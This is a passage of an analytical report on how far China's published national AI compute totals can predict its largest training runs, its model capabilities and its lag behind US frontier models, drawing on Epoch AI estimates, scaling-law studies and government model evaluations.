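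### Why a government would publish the figure

Chinese officials present the total as an economic statistic. The vice minister who announced the 1,590 EFLOPS figure also spoke about the country's 6,000 AI companies and a new 60-billion-yuan investment fund. In July 2026 a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, cited the growth in computing power as evidence of progress in AI, according to 人民网's *截至6月底全国智能算力规模达到去年同期2.8倍* (2026). The NDA's annual report described China's capacity as the second largest in the world, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026).

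The statistic also helps officials manage construction. The 2023 plan set annual targets and called for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where less than half the rack space was full. The government has since set a much higher target for 2030. Guo Liang, an engineer at a state research academy, said in People's Daily's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026) that technological competition and security were among the considerations behind the 2030 target.

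Local officials and data-centre operators have reason to report high figures if their superiors judge them against targets. A high total also supports Beijing's case against American export controls, because it suggests that the controls have failed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company wants to sell more chips to China, has argued that the country already has enough compute to build frontier AI.

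Chinese AI companies have the opposite incentive. Corvino thinks they underreport their compute because this makes their engineering look more efficient and draws less attention from export-control officials. To allow for this, he raised DeepSeek's published figure for one training run by half. A company with smuggled chips has another reason to leave them out of any report, since a record of them could lead American investigators to its suppliers.

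The national total could therefore contain overstated figures from local governments and omissions by companies, which would partly cancel out, and outsiders could not easily tell. If the errors in Zakaria's three domestic components are independent, his 90 percent range for chips inside China is roughly 1.4 to 2.7 million H100e. Even if the official figure of 1.61 million were about 15 percent too high, or left out 40 percent of the country's chips, the true total would still fall within that range.

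A treaty would change the government's incentives. Under a cap on national compute, understating its total could let China hide chips above the limit. If the treaty instead set each country's allowance in proportion to its starting capacity, overstating that capacity would bring a larger allowance. An accurate voluntary statistic would therefore be weak evidence that a later treaty declaration was honest. But the published series would make some lies harder, because China would have to explain any declaration far below the 2,592 EFLOPS it has already announced.

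## From a national total to the largest training run

A country with two million H100e could put half of them into one enormous training run. It could also spread them over hundreds of companies that serve chatbots, rank videos and train small models, and its national compute total would be the same. To estimate the largest run, an analyst has to divide the total:

largest run = national speed × leading developer's share × share given to one run × utilisation × duration

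The leading developer is the one that can put the most compute into a single run. Utilisation is again the share of peak speed that the chips deliver, here averaged over the whole run, including stoppages.

China's official total for June 2026 is 2,185 EFLOPS. If the leading developer has 10 percent of it, or about 221,000 H100e, and uses a quarter of that for one run, the run has about 55,000 H100e. At 35 percent utilisation, they perform 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 1.65 × 10^26 FLOP over 100 days (8.64 million seconds).

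None of the last four inputs comes from the total, and these values are only illustrative. The result changes enormously if all four are low or all four are high:

| Input | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer's share | 5% | 10% | 25% | 5 |
| Share given to one run | 10% | 25% | 50% | 5 |
| Utilisation | 25% | 35% | 45% | 1.8 |
| Duration | 60 days | 100 days | 150 days | 2.5 |
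| Largest run (FLOP) | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1.65 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 112 |

The true answer would reach either extreme only if all four guesses were wrong in the same direction. If each range has a 90 percent chance of containing the truth and the errors are independent, the combined 90 percent range is about 4 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26, still a factor of 12. Most of that uncertainty comes from the two shares. The estimate depends only on their product, the fraction of the country's compute that goes into one run, which is 2.5 percent in the middle case and between 0.5 and 12.5 percent at the extremes.

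### The leading developer's share

The best evidence on the first share is American, because OpenAI has disclosed its data centres' power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this power into chips by assuming that OpenAI rents roughly the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, which gives 1.74 million H100e for the end of 2025. As a check, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also estimates the number from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for the year, and gets 1.64 million.

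Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has similar estimates for five American developers:

| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
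| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The range for Google DeepMind is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its own products. The same problem arises with any large Chinese technology company, even if the total number of chips it owns is known.

OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the five developers together probably used less than half. The rest probably went to uses such as smaller developers' language models, recommendation systems, and models for images, biology and robotics. OpenAI had about 12 percent of the American total of roughly 15 million H100e, so the middle value of 10 percent is reasonable for the United States.

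Only scattered figures are available for China. According to Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors in July 2026 that his company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. That is about 10,000 H100e, or less than half a percent of the national total, though DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, disclosed spending $216 million on computing for research and development (R&D) between mid-2024 and mid-2025. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, that would rent 8,000 to 16,000 H100-class chips for the whole year, or 1 to 2 percent of the official total for June 2025.

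The big internet companies have more compute. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 123,000 H100e, which ByteDance may own and use, though Epoch calls this speculative. If it does, this site alone would give ByteDance 5 or 6 percent of the national total. It is therefore plausible that China's leading developer has 10 percent of the total, but there is much less evidence for this than for the American figure.

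Shares can also change quickly while the total stays the same. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, with about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. The deal added no chips to the American total, but it gave Anthropic extra compute equal to a quarter of what it had at the end of 2025.

### The share given to one run

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, and used most of it for R&D in 2024. Only a small part of the R&D compute goes into the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that, developers run smaller experiments, generate synthetic training data and train models that they never release.

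Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, measured this for three companies. The Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their R&D computing costs when they listed in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu converted estimates of the training compute for most of their released models into dollars, using the chips' speed, their utilisation and the price of a chip-hour. Final runs accounted for 12.3 percent of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. An earlier estimate put OpenAI's 2024 share at 9.6 percent. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and falls to about 12 percent without that model's family.

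These percentages describe a year's spending, while the formula uses the share of a developer's computing speed that goes to the run while it lasts. A developer that gives a quarter of its chips to one run for 100 days uses 6.8 percent of its chip-time for the year. If half of its chip-time goes to R&D, the run takes about 14 percent of R&D chip-time. This is similar to what the three companies spent, although their percentages cover all the models each released in a year. A run using half the chips for 150 days would take 41 percent of R&D chip-time, nearly twice MiniMax's figure. Final runs also keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the FLOP is somewhat higher than their share of the money. Still, a company that spends like these three is unlikely to reach the high end of the table.

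The illustrative utilisation looks too high for China. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for the main phase of training on Nvidia's H800, and less for reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time generating answers. For Huawei's chips, Cunningham assumes 30 percent while the run is making progress, which failures and restarts limit to 40 to 75 percent of the elapsed time. Overall utilisation is then 12 to 22.5 percent. At 20 percent, the middle estimate for China falls from 1.65 × 10^26 to about 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

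### Checking the formula against known runs

According to Epoch AI, the largest publicly known training run is the one for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Larger runs have probably followed, since Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but leading developers disclose little about their newest models.

In February 2025 Colossus 1 had about 200,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's data on large sites. At 35 percent utilisation, the whole site would have needed 84 days to train Grok 4. The United States probably had 5 to 8 million H100e in the first half of 2025, judging by Epoch's estimates that the world total tripled that year and that 72 percent of the chips are in the country. The run would therefore have used about 2.5 to 4 percent of the country's total computing speed, close to the formula's middle value.

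xAI had the least compute of the five American developers at the end of 2025, and its run would have taken up most of its chips. An analyst who assumed that the developer with the most compute would give a quarter of it to one run would have estimated the size of the largest run about right but attributed it to the wrong company.

The same inputs give a poor estimate for China. Cunningham estimates that the main training phase of Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot has not disclosed how much training data it used, so he assumed 35 trillion tokens. The formula's middle result for China is seven times as large as his estimate. The two would match if the run used only 0.4 percent of China's declared speed, with the same utilisation and duration.

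LongCat-2.0, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, was smaller still. Meituan said it trained the model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips, and Cunningham calculates that the training took about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP and 33 days. At his range of 12 to 22.5 percent utilisation, the cluster's peak speed would be 16 to 29 EFLOPS, or around 1 percent of the national total.

Corvino's estimate of Chinese demand also suggests smaller runs. He estimated for ChinaTalk that all Chinese training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year, including experiments and failed runs. That is 107 times the hours DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so at DeepSeek's efficiency China's annual training would total about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Corvino divides this total among five major developers, ten mid-sized ones, several state and military-adjacent organisations, and specialised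 work such as video models and simulations for self-driving cars. A single run of 1.65 × 10^26 FLOP would use about half of it. His figures are rough, but they would have to be several times too low for a run that large to look ordinary.

It isn't clear why the known Chinese runs are so small compared with the national total. Chinese companies may spread their compute more thinly than American ones, or they may have made larger runs that nobody outside knows about. Some large runs may also have used rented chips abroad, which the total leaves out. An analyst who assumed that China's largest run used the same share of national compute as America's could overestimate its size sevenfold.

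### Sites, owners and chip types

Chips that train a model together have to exchange updates continuously, and a slow or failed machine can hold up thousands of others. Developers therefore prefer to train at one site with very fast internal connections. If an analyst knows the size of the country's largest sites, the national total matters much less for estimating its largest training run.

The VNET site in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China that Epoch AI tracks. If all of its 123,000 H100e worked on one run for 100 days at 12 to 22.5 percent utilisation, they would perform 1.3 to 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Even at 45 percent for 150 days, they would reach 7 × 10^26, less than half the table's high figure. The site's computers can draw 221 megawatts, and its owner can't add many more chips of the same kind until it completes more buildings, which Epoch expects in late 2027.

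American sites are far larger than Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's Horinger site, with 81,000 H100e, at 7 percent of xAI's Colossus 2, which implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100e. Trivium China (2026) reported in May that all of Inner Mongolia had 277 EFLOPS of AI compute, about 17 percent of the national total, and that this was roughly the size of Colossus 1. So a country that builds a few giant sites can support a much larger training run than one that spreads the same total across many medium-sized sites.

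The estimates for individual sites can be badly wrong. In June 2026, Epoch AI's list gave Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei about 130,000 H100e. By mid-July, Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* gave it 32,000, on the assumption that the site uses H20s, which have reduced arithmetic speed. Epoch's tracking also covers only about 44 percent of the world's AI compute, so it could have missed a larger Chinese site.

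The size of the largest run also depends on who owns the chips. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and a single company's board could decide to put a million chips into one run. If a country's chips are divided among hundreds of owners, a large run requires contracts with many of them, which takes time and attracts attention.

Some chips are also poor candidates for a large run. Chinese developers often use domestic chips to serve users but rarely for the main training of large models, according to Epoch AI's study of Chinese job advertisements. Different brands use different software, communication systems and number formats, and Cunningham found little public evidence that anyone had trained one model across several of them. Of the 1.82 million H100e that Zakaria places inside China, only about 690,000 come from foreign chips other than the H20. Huawei's chips account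 for about 700,000 more, but they belong to several generations. An analyst studying a single run should probably total these groups separately.

### Joining sites and borrowing chips

If a developer could train across several sites, the size of each site would no longer cap the run, and the analyst would have only the national total as an upper limit. It is uncertain how well this works over long distances. In December 2025 China opened a research network that connects 40 cities, and Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats a claim that the network reaches 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl sells data-centre services, and the claim is weak evidence that anyone could train a frontier model this way. Shorter distances are easier. Epoch counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them.

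A run can also take place outside the country. Zakaria estimates that Chinese companies already rented about a million H100e abroad. Epoch AI lists a data centre at Nusajaya in Malaysia with about 280,000 H100e in April 2026, more than twice the size of the VNET site, but does not identify its user. If a Chinese company rented all of it, China's largest run could take place there and use none of the capacity in the official total. The American rule of November 2026 against such rentals makes this harder.

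Governments can also requisition chips. A state that considered a model vital to its security could order cloud companies to stop serving customers and turn their machines over to one project. It would lose much commercial service and would still have to connect the sites. The shares in the formula describe how companies divide compute in ordinary times, so they are a poor guide to what a government could do in an emergency.

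### What a country makes and what it could make

The analyst may want to estimate the largest run a country is making or the largest it could make. The first depends on what developers have chosen to do. To estimate the second, the analyst can set both shares to 100 percent, which leaves the total, utilisation and duration as the remaining inputs.

If every chip in China's official total were used for one run for 100 days at 35 percent utilisation, the run would reach 6.6 × 10^27 FLOP, about 275 times the estimate for Kimi K3. This is far more than China could manage in practice. A more realistic project might use all of Huawei's chips, which at 12 to 22.5 percent utilisation would perform 0.7 to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in the same time. Even that would require linking several generations of chips across many sites.

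A longer run would raise these figures. Epoch AI calculates that a run stops being worthwhile at about 8.6 months, with a range of 6 to 14, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish ahead. At 35 percent utilisation for 8.6 months, the whole declared fleet would perform about 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP. A rival that trusts the total can therefore be fairly sure that no run of 10^29 FLOP is under way in China. It can't rule out a run of 10^27 FLOP, the ceiling in two of the proposed treaties, because completing one in 100 days would take only 15 percent of the declared capacity.

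The total therefore sets an upper limit on what a country could do with its declared chips, but no lower limit on what it is doing. The upper limit is so high that it hardly narrows the estimate of an actual training run. It is somewhat useful to a rival planning for the worst case, but much less useful to one that wants to know how good the country's models are today.

Even within a single company, total compute can be much larger than what the largest training run uses. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of the year, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have tied up around half of them for three months. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, said this "would be pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI needed the chips to serve users and run experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor,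 GPT-4.5, even as the company's R&D compute spending was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

A country with more chips may do more training runs rather than larger ones. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by December 2025 the world's largest data centre could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. The site would have added the same number of EFLOPS to the national total whether its owner used the month for 20 experiments or for part of one very large run.

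## From training compute to model capability

Once the analyst has an estimate of the largest training run, which might be uncertain by a factor of ten or so, the next step is to work out how good the resulting model is. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law for language models, which showed that a model's error falls by a constant proportion each time its training compute rises tenfold. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues split compute into the two things developers spend it on, a bigger model and more data:

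error = F + A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, a and b are constants fitted to experiments. F is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became.

These formulas give a model's error in predicting text. A rival wants to know what the model can do, such as write software or break into a network, so the analyst needs a formula for test scores instead.

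### What compute explains

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated such a formula from 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They calculated each model's training compute as six FLOP per parameter per token and compared it with the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They adjusted the scores for lucky guesses and fitted this equation:

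log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. A score of 70 percent has odds of 2.33 and log-odds of 0.85. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.2 and would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent.

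The period effect covers improvements in methods that spread through the whole industry, which let a developer in late 2024 match an early 2023 score with about 7.5 times less compute. The developer effect covers whatever one company does better than others in all its models. Compared with small developers, Microsoft, whose models were mostly small, got about 60 times as much out of its compute, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the estimated effects in the full sample are barely larger than their standard errors, so these companies' efficiency is unclear.

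The model effect is the difference in compute efficiency that remains among models from the same developer after allowing for release date. Models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, and 186 times as efficiently on a mathematics test.

Compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45 percent among models from ten major developers. But Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. To get this figure, they took the highest-scoring models from the first and last periods of their data and calculated how much each term in the equation contributed to each model's score. Compute contributed 77 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 88 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

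The 80 to 90 percent figure breaks down the scores of two models after the fact. It does not mean that an analyst who knows a frontier model's compute can predict its score to within 10 or 20 percent. The figure also depends on a doubtful estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate equivalent to about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, but Epoch AI expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

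If Epoch is right, compute at the frontier grew at most about 600-fold over the period, instead of nearly 5,000-fold. This would also explain more than half of GPT-4.5's shortfall relative to what its compute predicted. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without any estimates from that source, compute was still the main reason for progress at the frontier, so this general conclusion is more reliable than the percentage.

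The 0.79 figure may also be too high for the models a rival cares about most. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the larger models from major developers, ten times as much compute added 0.47 to the log-odds.

### From a range of compute to a range of scores

Suppose an analyst's middle estimate of a training run's compute implies a score of 70 percent, but the true amount could be about three times higher or lower, a tenfold range overall. A change of half a power of ten in either direction shifts the log-odds by 0.39, so the log-odds range from 0.45 to 1.24 and the score from 61 to 78 percent.

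| Expected score | Tenfold range of compute, at 0.79 | Tenfold range of compute, at 0.47 | Compute known exactly, 41-fold range of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40–60% | 44–56% | 35–65% |
| 70% | 61–78% | 65–75% | 55–82% |
| 90% | 86–93% | 88–92% | 83–94% |

The range in the last column covers the middle 80 percent of one developer's models, assuming their efficiency varies evenly around the average. In every row, this range is wider than those in the other columns, so a rival that learned the exact compute of a run would still face more uncertainty from the developer's methods than it had removed.

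It's hard to judge how much 17 points on an exam matter, so it helps to convert the range into months of progress. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), better algorithms double effective compute about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold increase a year. With frontier training compute also growing fivefold a year, effective compute grows about 14-fold a year, so a factor of ten corresponds to about ten months of progress.

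A factor of ten in training compute could correspond to a much longer gap in time, because the best models have often not been the ones with the most compute. Epoch notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. At that rate of growth, a factor of ten corresponds to at least 19 months. In either case, compute totals would not reveal a six-month lead.

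### Reasoning models and GPT-5

The data end in March 2025, just as reasoning models were becoming dominant. These models write out long chains of working before they answer, and OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Mertens and colleagues left out ten of them because nobody had recorded how much compute they used while answering. With those ten included, training compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

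Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models that don't reason. The 0.79 estimate comes from models that don't reason, which were already falling behind when the data ended, so an analyst in December 2026 should treat it as a rough guide at most.

The old relationship between training compute and capability can fail, as GPT-5 shows. Released in August 2025, it beat GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search, although OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a huge body of text. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns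 from its scores.

Developers had typically used 100 times as much compute on pre-training, the earlier stage, as on post-training. With the new methods, tripling the post-training budget was at least as useful as tripling the pre-training budget. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that used to spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same amount as before on post-training.

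Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled during 2025. A rival who knew only that total would have expected GPT-5's training run to be larger than GPT-4.5's, while a rival who knew the run's actual size would have expected GPT-5 to be the weaker model.

GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but this may have been a temporary exception. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would match pre-training compute in eight months, and further gains would again require larger training runs. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. But a rival could not have known in advance when such an exception would begin or end.

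### Compute spent on answering

A reasoning model's ability also depends on how long it works on each problem. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a test of Moonshot's model on office work such as preparing spreadsheets and presentations. Kimi K3 scored just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (1543 to 1574) and far above its own predecessor (816). But it took nearly an hour per task on average and cost more to run than Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

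A state with many spare chips could get better results than the public does from the same model by letting it think for longer or running many copies on the same problem. An estimate based only on training compute leaves out this gain. The returns diminish, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, so a modest model can't be made arbitrarily good this way. Still, the chips an analyst subtracts as "serving users" when estimating the largest training run can add to what the country's best system can do.

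### Copying from stronger models

A developer can also use distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reviews the evidence and tentatively concludes that this can cut the compute needed for a given ability several-fold. For example, Olmo 3, an open model trained partly through distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data.

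Distilling a model doesn't take much data. Developers have distilled DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the CCP, says that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models.

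Distillation has limits. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a distilled copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. Copies may also do better on the benchmarks their developers had in mind than on other tasks. Epoch doubts that distillation makes up for a tenfold shortage of compute, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes it as only a partial explanation for China's results.

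The capability of a Chinese model therefore depends partly on compute that American companies paid for. An estimate of capability based only on China's compute total would tend to be too low, by an amount that depends on how much Chinese developers copied from American models.

### DeepSeek's training cost

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model with about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. At a rental price of $2 an hour, this came to about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, followed in January 2025 and performed close to OpenAI's best reasoning model on some benchmarks. Gul (2026) notes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that American technology stocks then lost about $1 trillion in value.

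Many people mistook the $5.6 million for the whole cost of developing a frontier model, and Epoch considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated. Epoch estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. That tenfold difference is large, but well within the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues later found among models from a single developer. They also rated DeepSeek's general efficiency as unremarkable for a major company.

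Knowing China's national compute total would not have helped investors predict this. The chips in the official total for June 2025 could have supplied 2.8 million chip-hours in about three and a half hours, and nobody doubted that China had enough chips for such a run. Investors were surprised that DeepSeek had made such a good model with so few chips.

### The compute gap and the capability gap

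The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, by Epoch AI's count. Gaps between companies can be larger; in 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If compute determined capability, China's best models should be far behind.

Most estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind the frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Epoch AI reports that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months, and every model at the top of its index has been American.

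Other measures compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so these comparisons give an indirect measure of the national gap. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

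Percentages make the gap look smaller. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7 percent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell from 9 percent in May 2026 to 6 percent in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October. These percentages can't be converted into months, and they shrink automatically when the best models approach the top score on a test.

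Even the gap in months between Chinese and American models depends on how it is measured. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models only every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has an exact American equal. The measured gap therefore depends on whether the Chinese model is compared with the next better or the next worse American one. The blogger prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's models and compare the lines.

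The type of task can matter more than any of this. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Claude Fable 5 in a test of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

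A week after Kimi K3's release, the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. When tested on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so 20 times on average.

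### How well compute predicts the gap

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch argues that compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. Epoch's best guess is that China's compute disadvantage has stayed about the same size, which would explain why its capability lag has too. Developers with more compute can run more experiments and so discover more. OpenAI and Google, both with plenty of compute, came up with modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Clever methods also spread in both directions, so they help the side with fewer chips less than one might expect.

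By the earlier arithmetic, a tenfold shortage of compute should produce a lag of at least ten months, but the measured lags are four to eight months. Distillation might account for the difference. If it cuts the compute Chinese developers need by a factor of three, the expected lag falls to between about five and ten months, close to the measured lags. But an analyst could choose that factor only after seeing the test results, so they could not have used it to predict the lag.

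Individual models fit the relationship between training compute and capability much less closely. Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3's main training phase used about a twentieth of the compute that xAI used for Grok 4 a year earlier. Better algorithms would explain about a threefold reduction over that year. Yet Artificial Analysis rated Kimi K3 as comparable to GPT-5.5, which CAISI found far ahead of models from the summer of 2025. Epoch suspects that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size, which would make its compute a poor guide to its ability.

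The advantage from extra compute may also shrink over time. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a mathematical model by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (Thompson also worked on the 809-model study). They compared a developer whose training budget grows 3.6-fold a year with one that always spends $1,000. The richer developer pulls ahead at first, but each increase in compute reduces its error by less, while cheaper chips and better algorithms help both developers, so their models' errors eventually converge. The researchers caution that this may not hold for models that learn from synthetic data or compete against adversaries, both of which are relevant to a military rival.

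Compute is a good predictor of model capability when the differences are very large. A country with only a thousandth of the frontier's training compute will not have a frontier model of its own. But the United States and China differ by a factor of about ten, and differences in efficiency and copying can offset much of that gap, so compute can't reliably show which of them has the better model at a given moment.

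### When a rival can test the model

DeepSeek published V4's weights, so CAISI could download the model and run it on its own chips. CAISI tested it on nine benchmarks in five fields, including a private software test that CAISI had built. V4 looked equal to American models from two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but CAISI's results put it level with GPT-5, from eight months earlier.

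CAISI's overall score for V4 has a margin of error of 28 points, or about 17 percent in the model's odds of solving a task. In Mertens and colleagues' equation, a tenfold uncertainty about training compute corresponds to a 2.2-fold range of odds. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but direct testing is clearly much more precise. It's also fast, as the assessment of Kimi K3 within a week showed. A rival that can test a model would learn almost nothing more about its quality from a national compute total.

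The total is more useful for judging how widely the country can use the model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still build an excellent product, but not in large numbers. Similarly, a country with less compute can train a competitive model but can't serve as many users or run as many copies at once.

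### Models that outsiders cannot test

Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their strongest models, while American companies mostly keep theirs secret and don't release some models at all. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, as saying in January 2026 that the gap with the US "may in fact be widening" because American companies have many unreleased models. A declared compute total would therefore interest a Chinese analyst more than an American one. This could change, since Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

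The best available method is to extrapolate from a released model. Suppose a rival tests a developer's latest public model, finds that it scores 70 percent, and believes that the developer has since completed a training run ten times as large. The equation predicts that the new model will score 79 percent if tenfold compute adds 0.47 to the log-odds, and 84 percent if it adds 0.79. Testing the earlier model gives the analyst some information about the developer's general efficiency. But the 41-fold spread in efficiency between models from the same developer corresponds to 1.27 in log-odds, which is more than the effect of the larger run.

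The analyst also has to know which developer to start from. Gul notes that dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models and that their releases often surprise even experienced observers. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a hedge fund. A secret government project might have no public model to compare with.

Totals can also stay fairly flat while an important ability changes quickly. China's official figure rose by 19 percent between June and September 2026. In July, the British and American testers found that the best Chinese model they had tried could not complete any of the 41 Chrome attacks. In September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. Different people ran different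 tests, so the improvement may have been less sudden than it looks. Outsiders could test Z.ai's model because the company had released it. If Z.ai had kept it secret, a 19 percent rise in the national total would have given a rival no reason to suspect that it existed.

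## From successive totals to development timelines

With two national totals, a rival can calculate a rate of growth, and with a third it can tell whether growth is speeding up or slowing down. China's official capacity rose from 788 EFLOPS in June 2025 to 1,590 in December 2025 and 2,185 in June 2026, so it added 802 EFLOPS in the first six months and 595 in the next six. An analyst with only the two June figures would see a 2.8-fold annual increase and might expect about 6,000 EFLOPS by June 2027, without knowing that growth had slowed.

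A total can therefore grow quickly even while the amount added each quarter stays flat or falls. If China kept adding 407 EFLOPS a quarter, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, its total would grow by 63 percent in the first year and 39 percent in the second.

### Growth in China and the world

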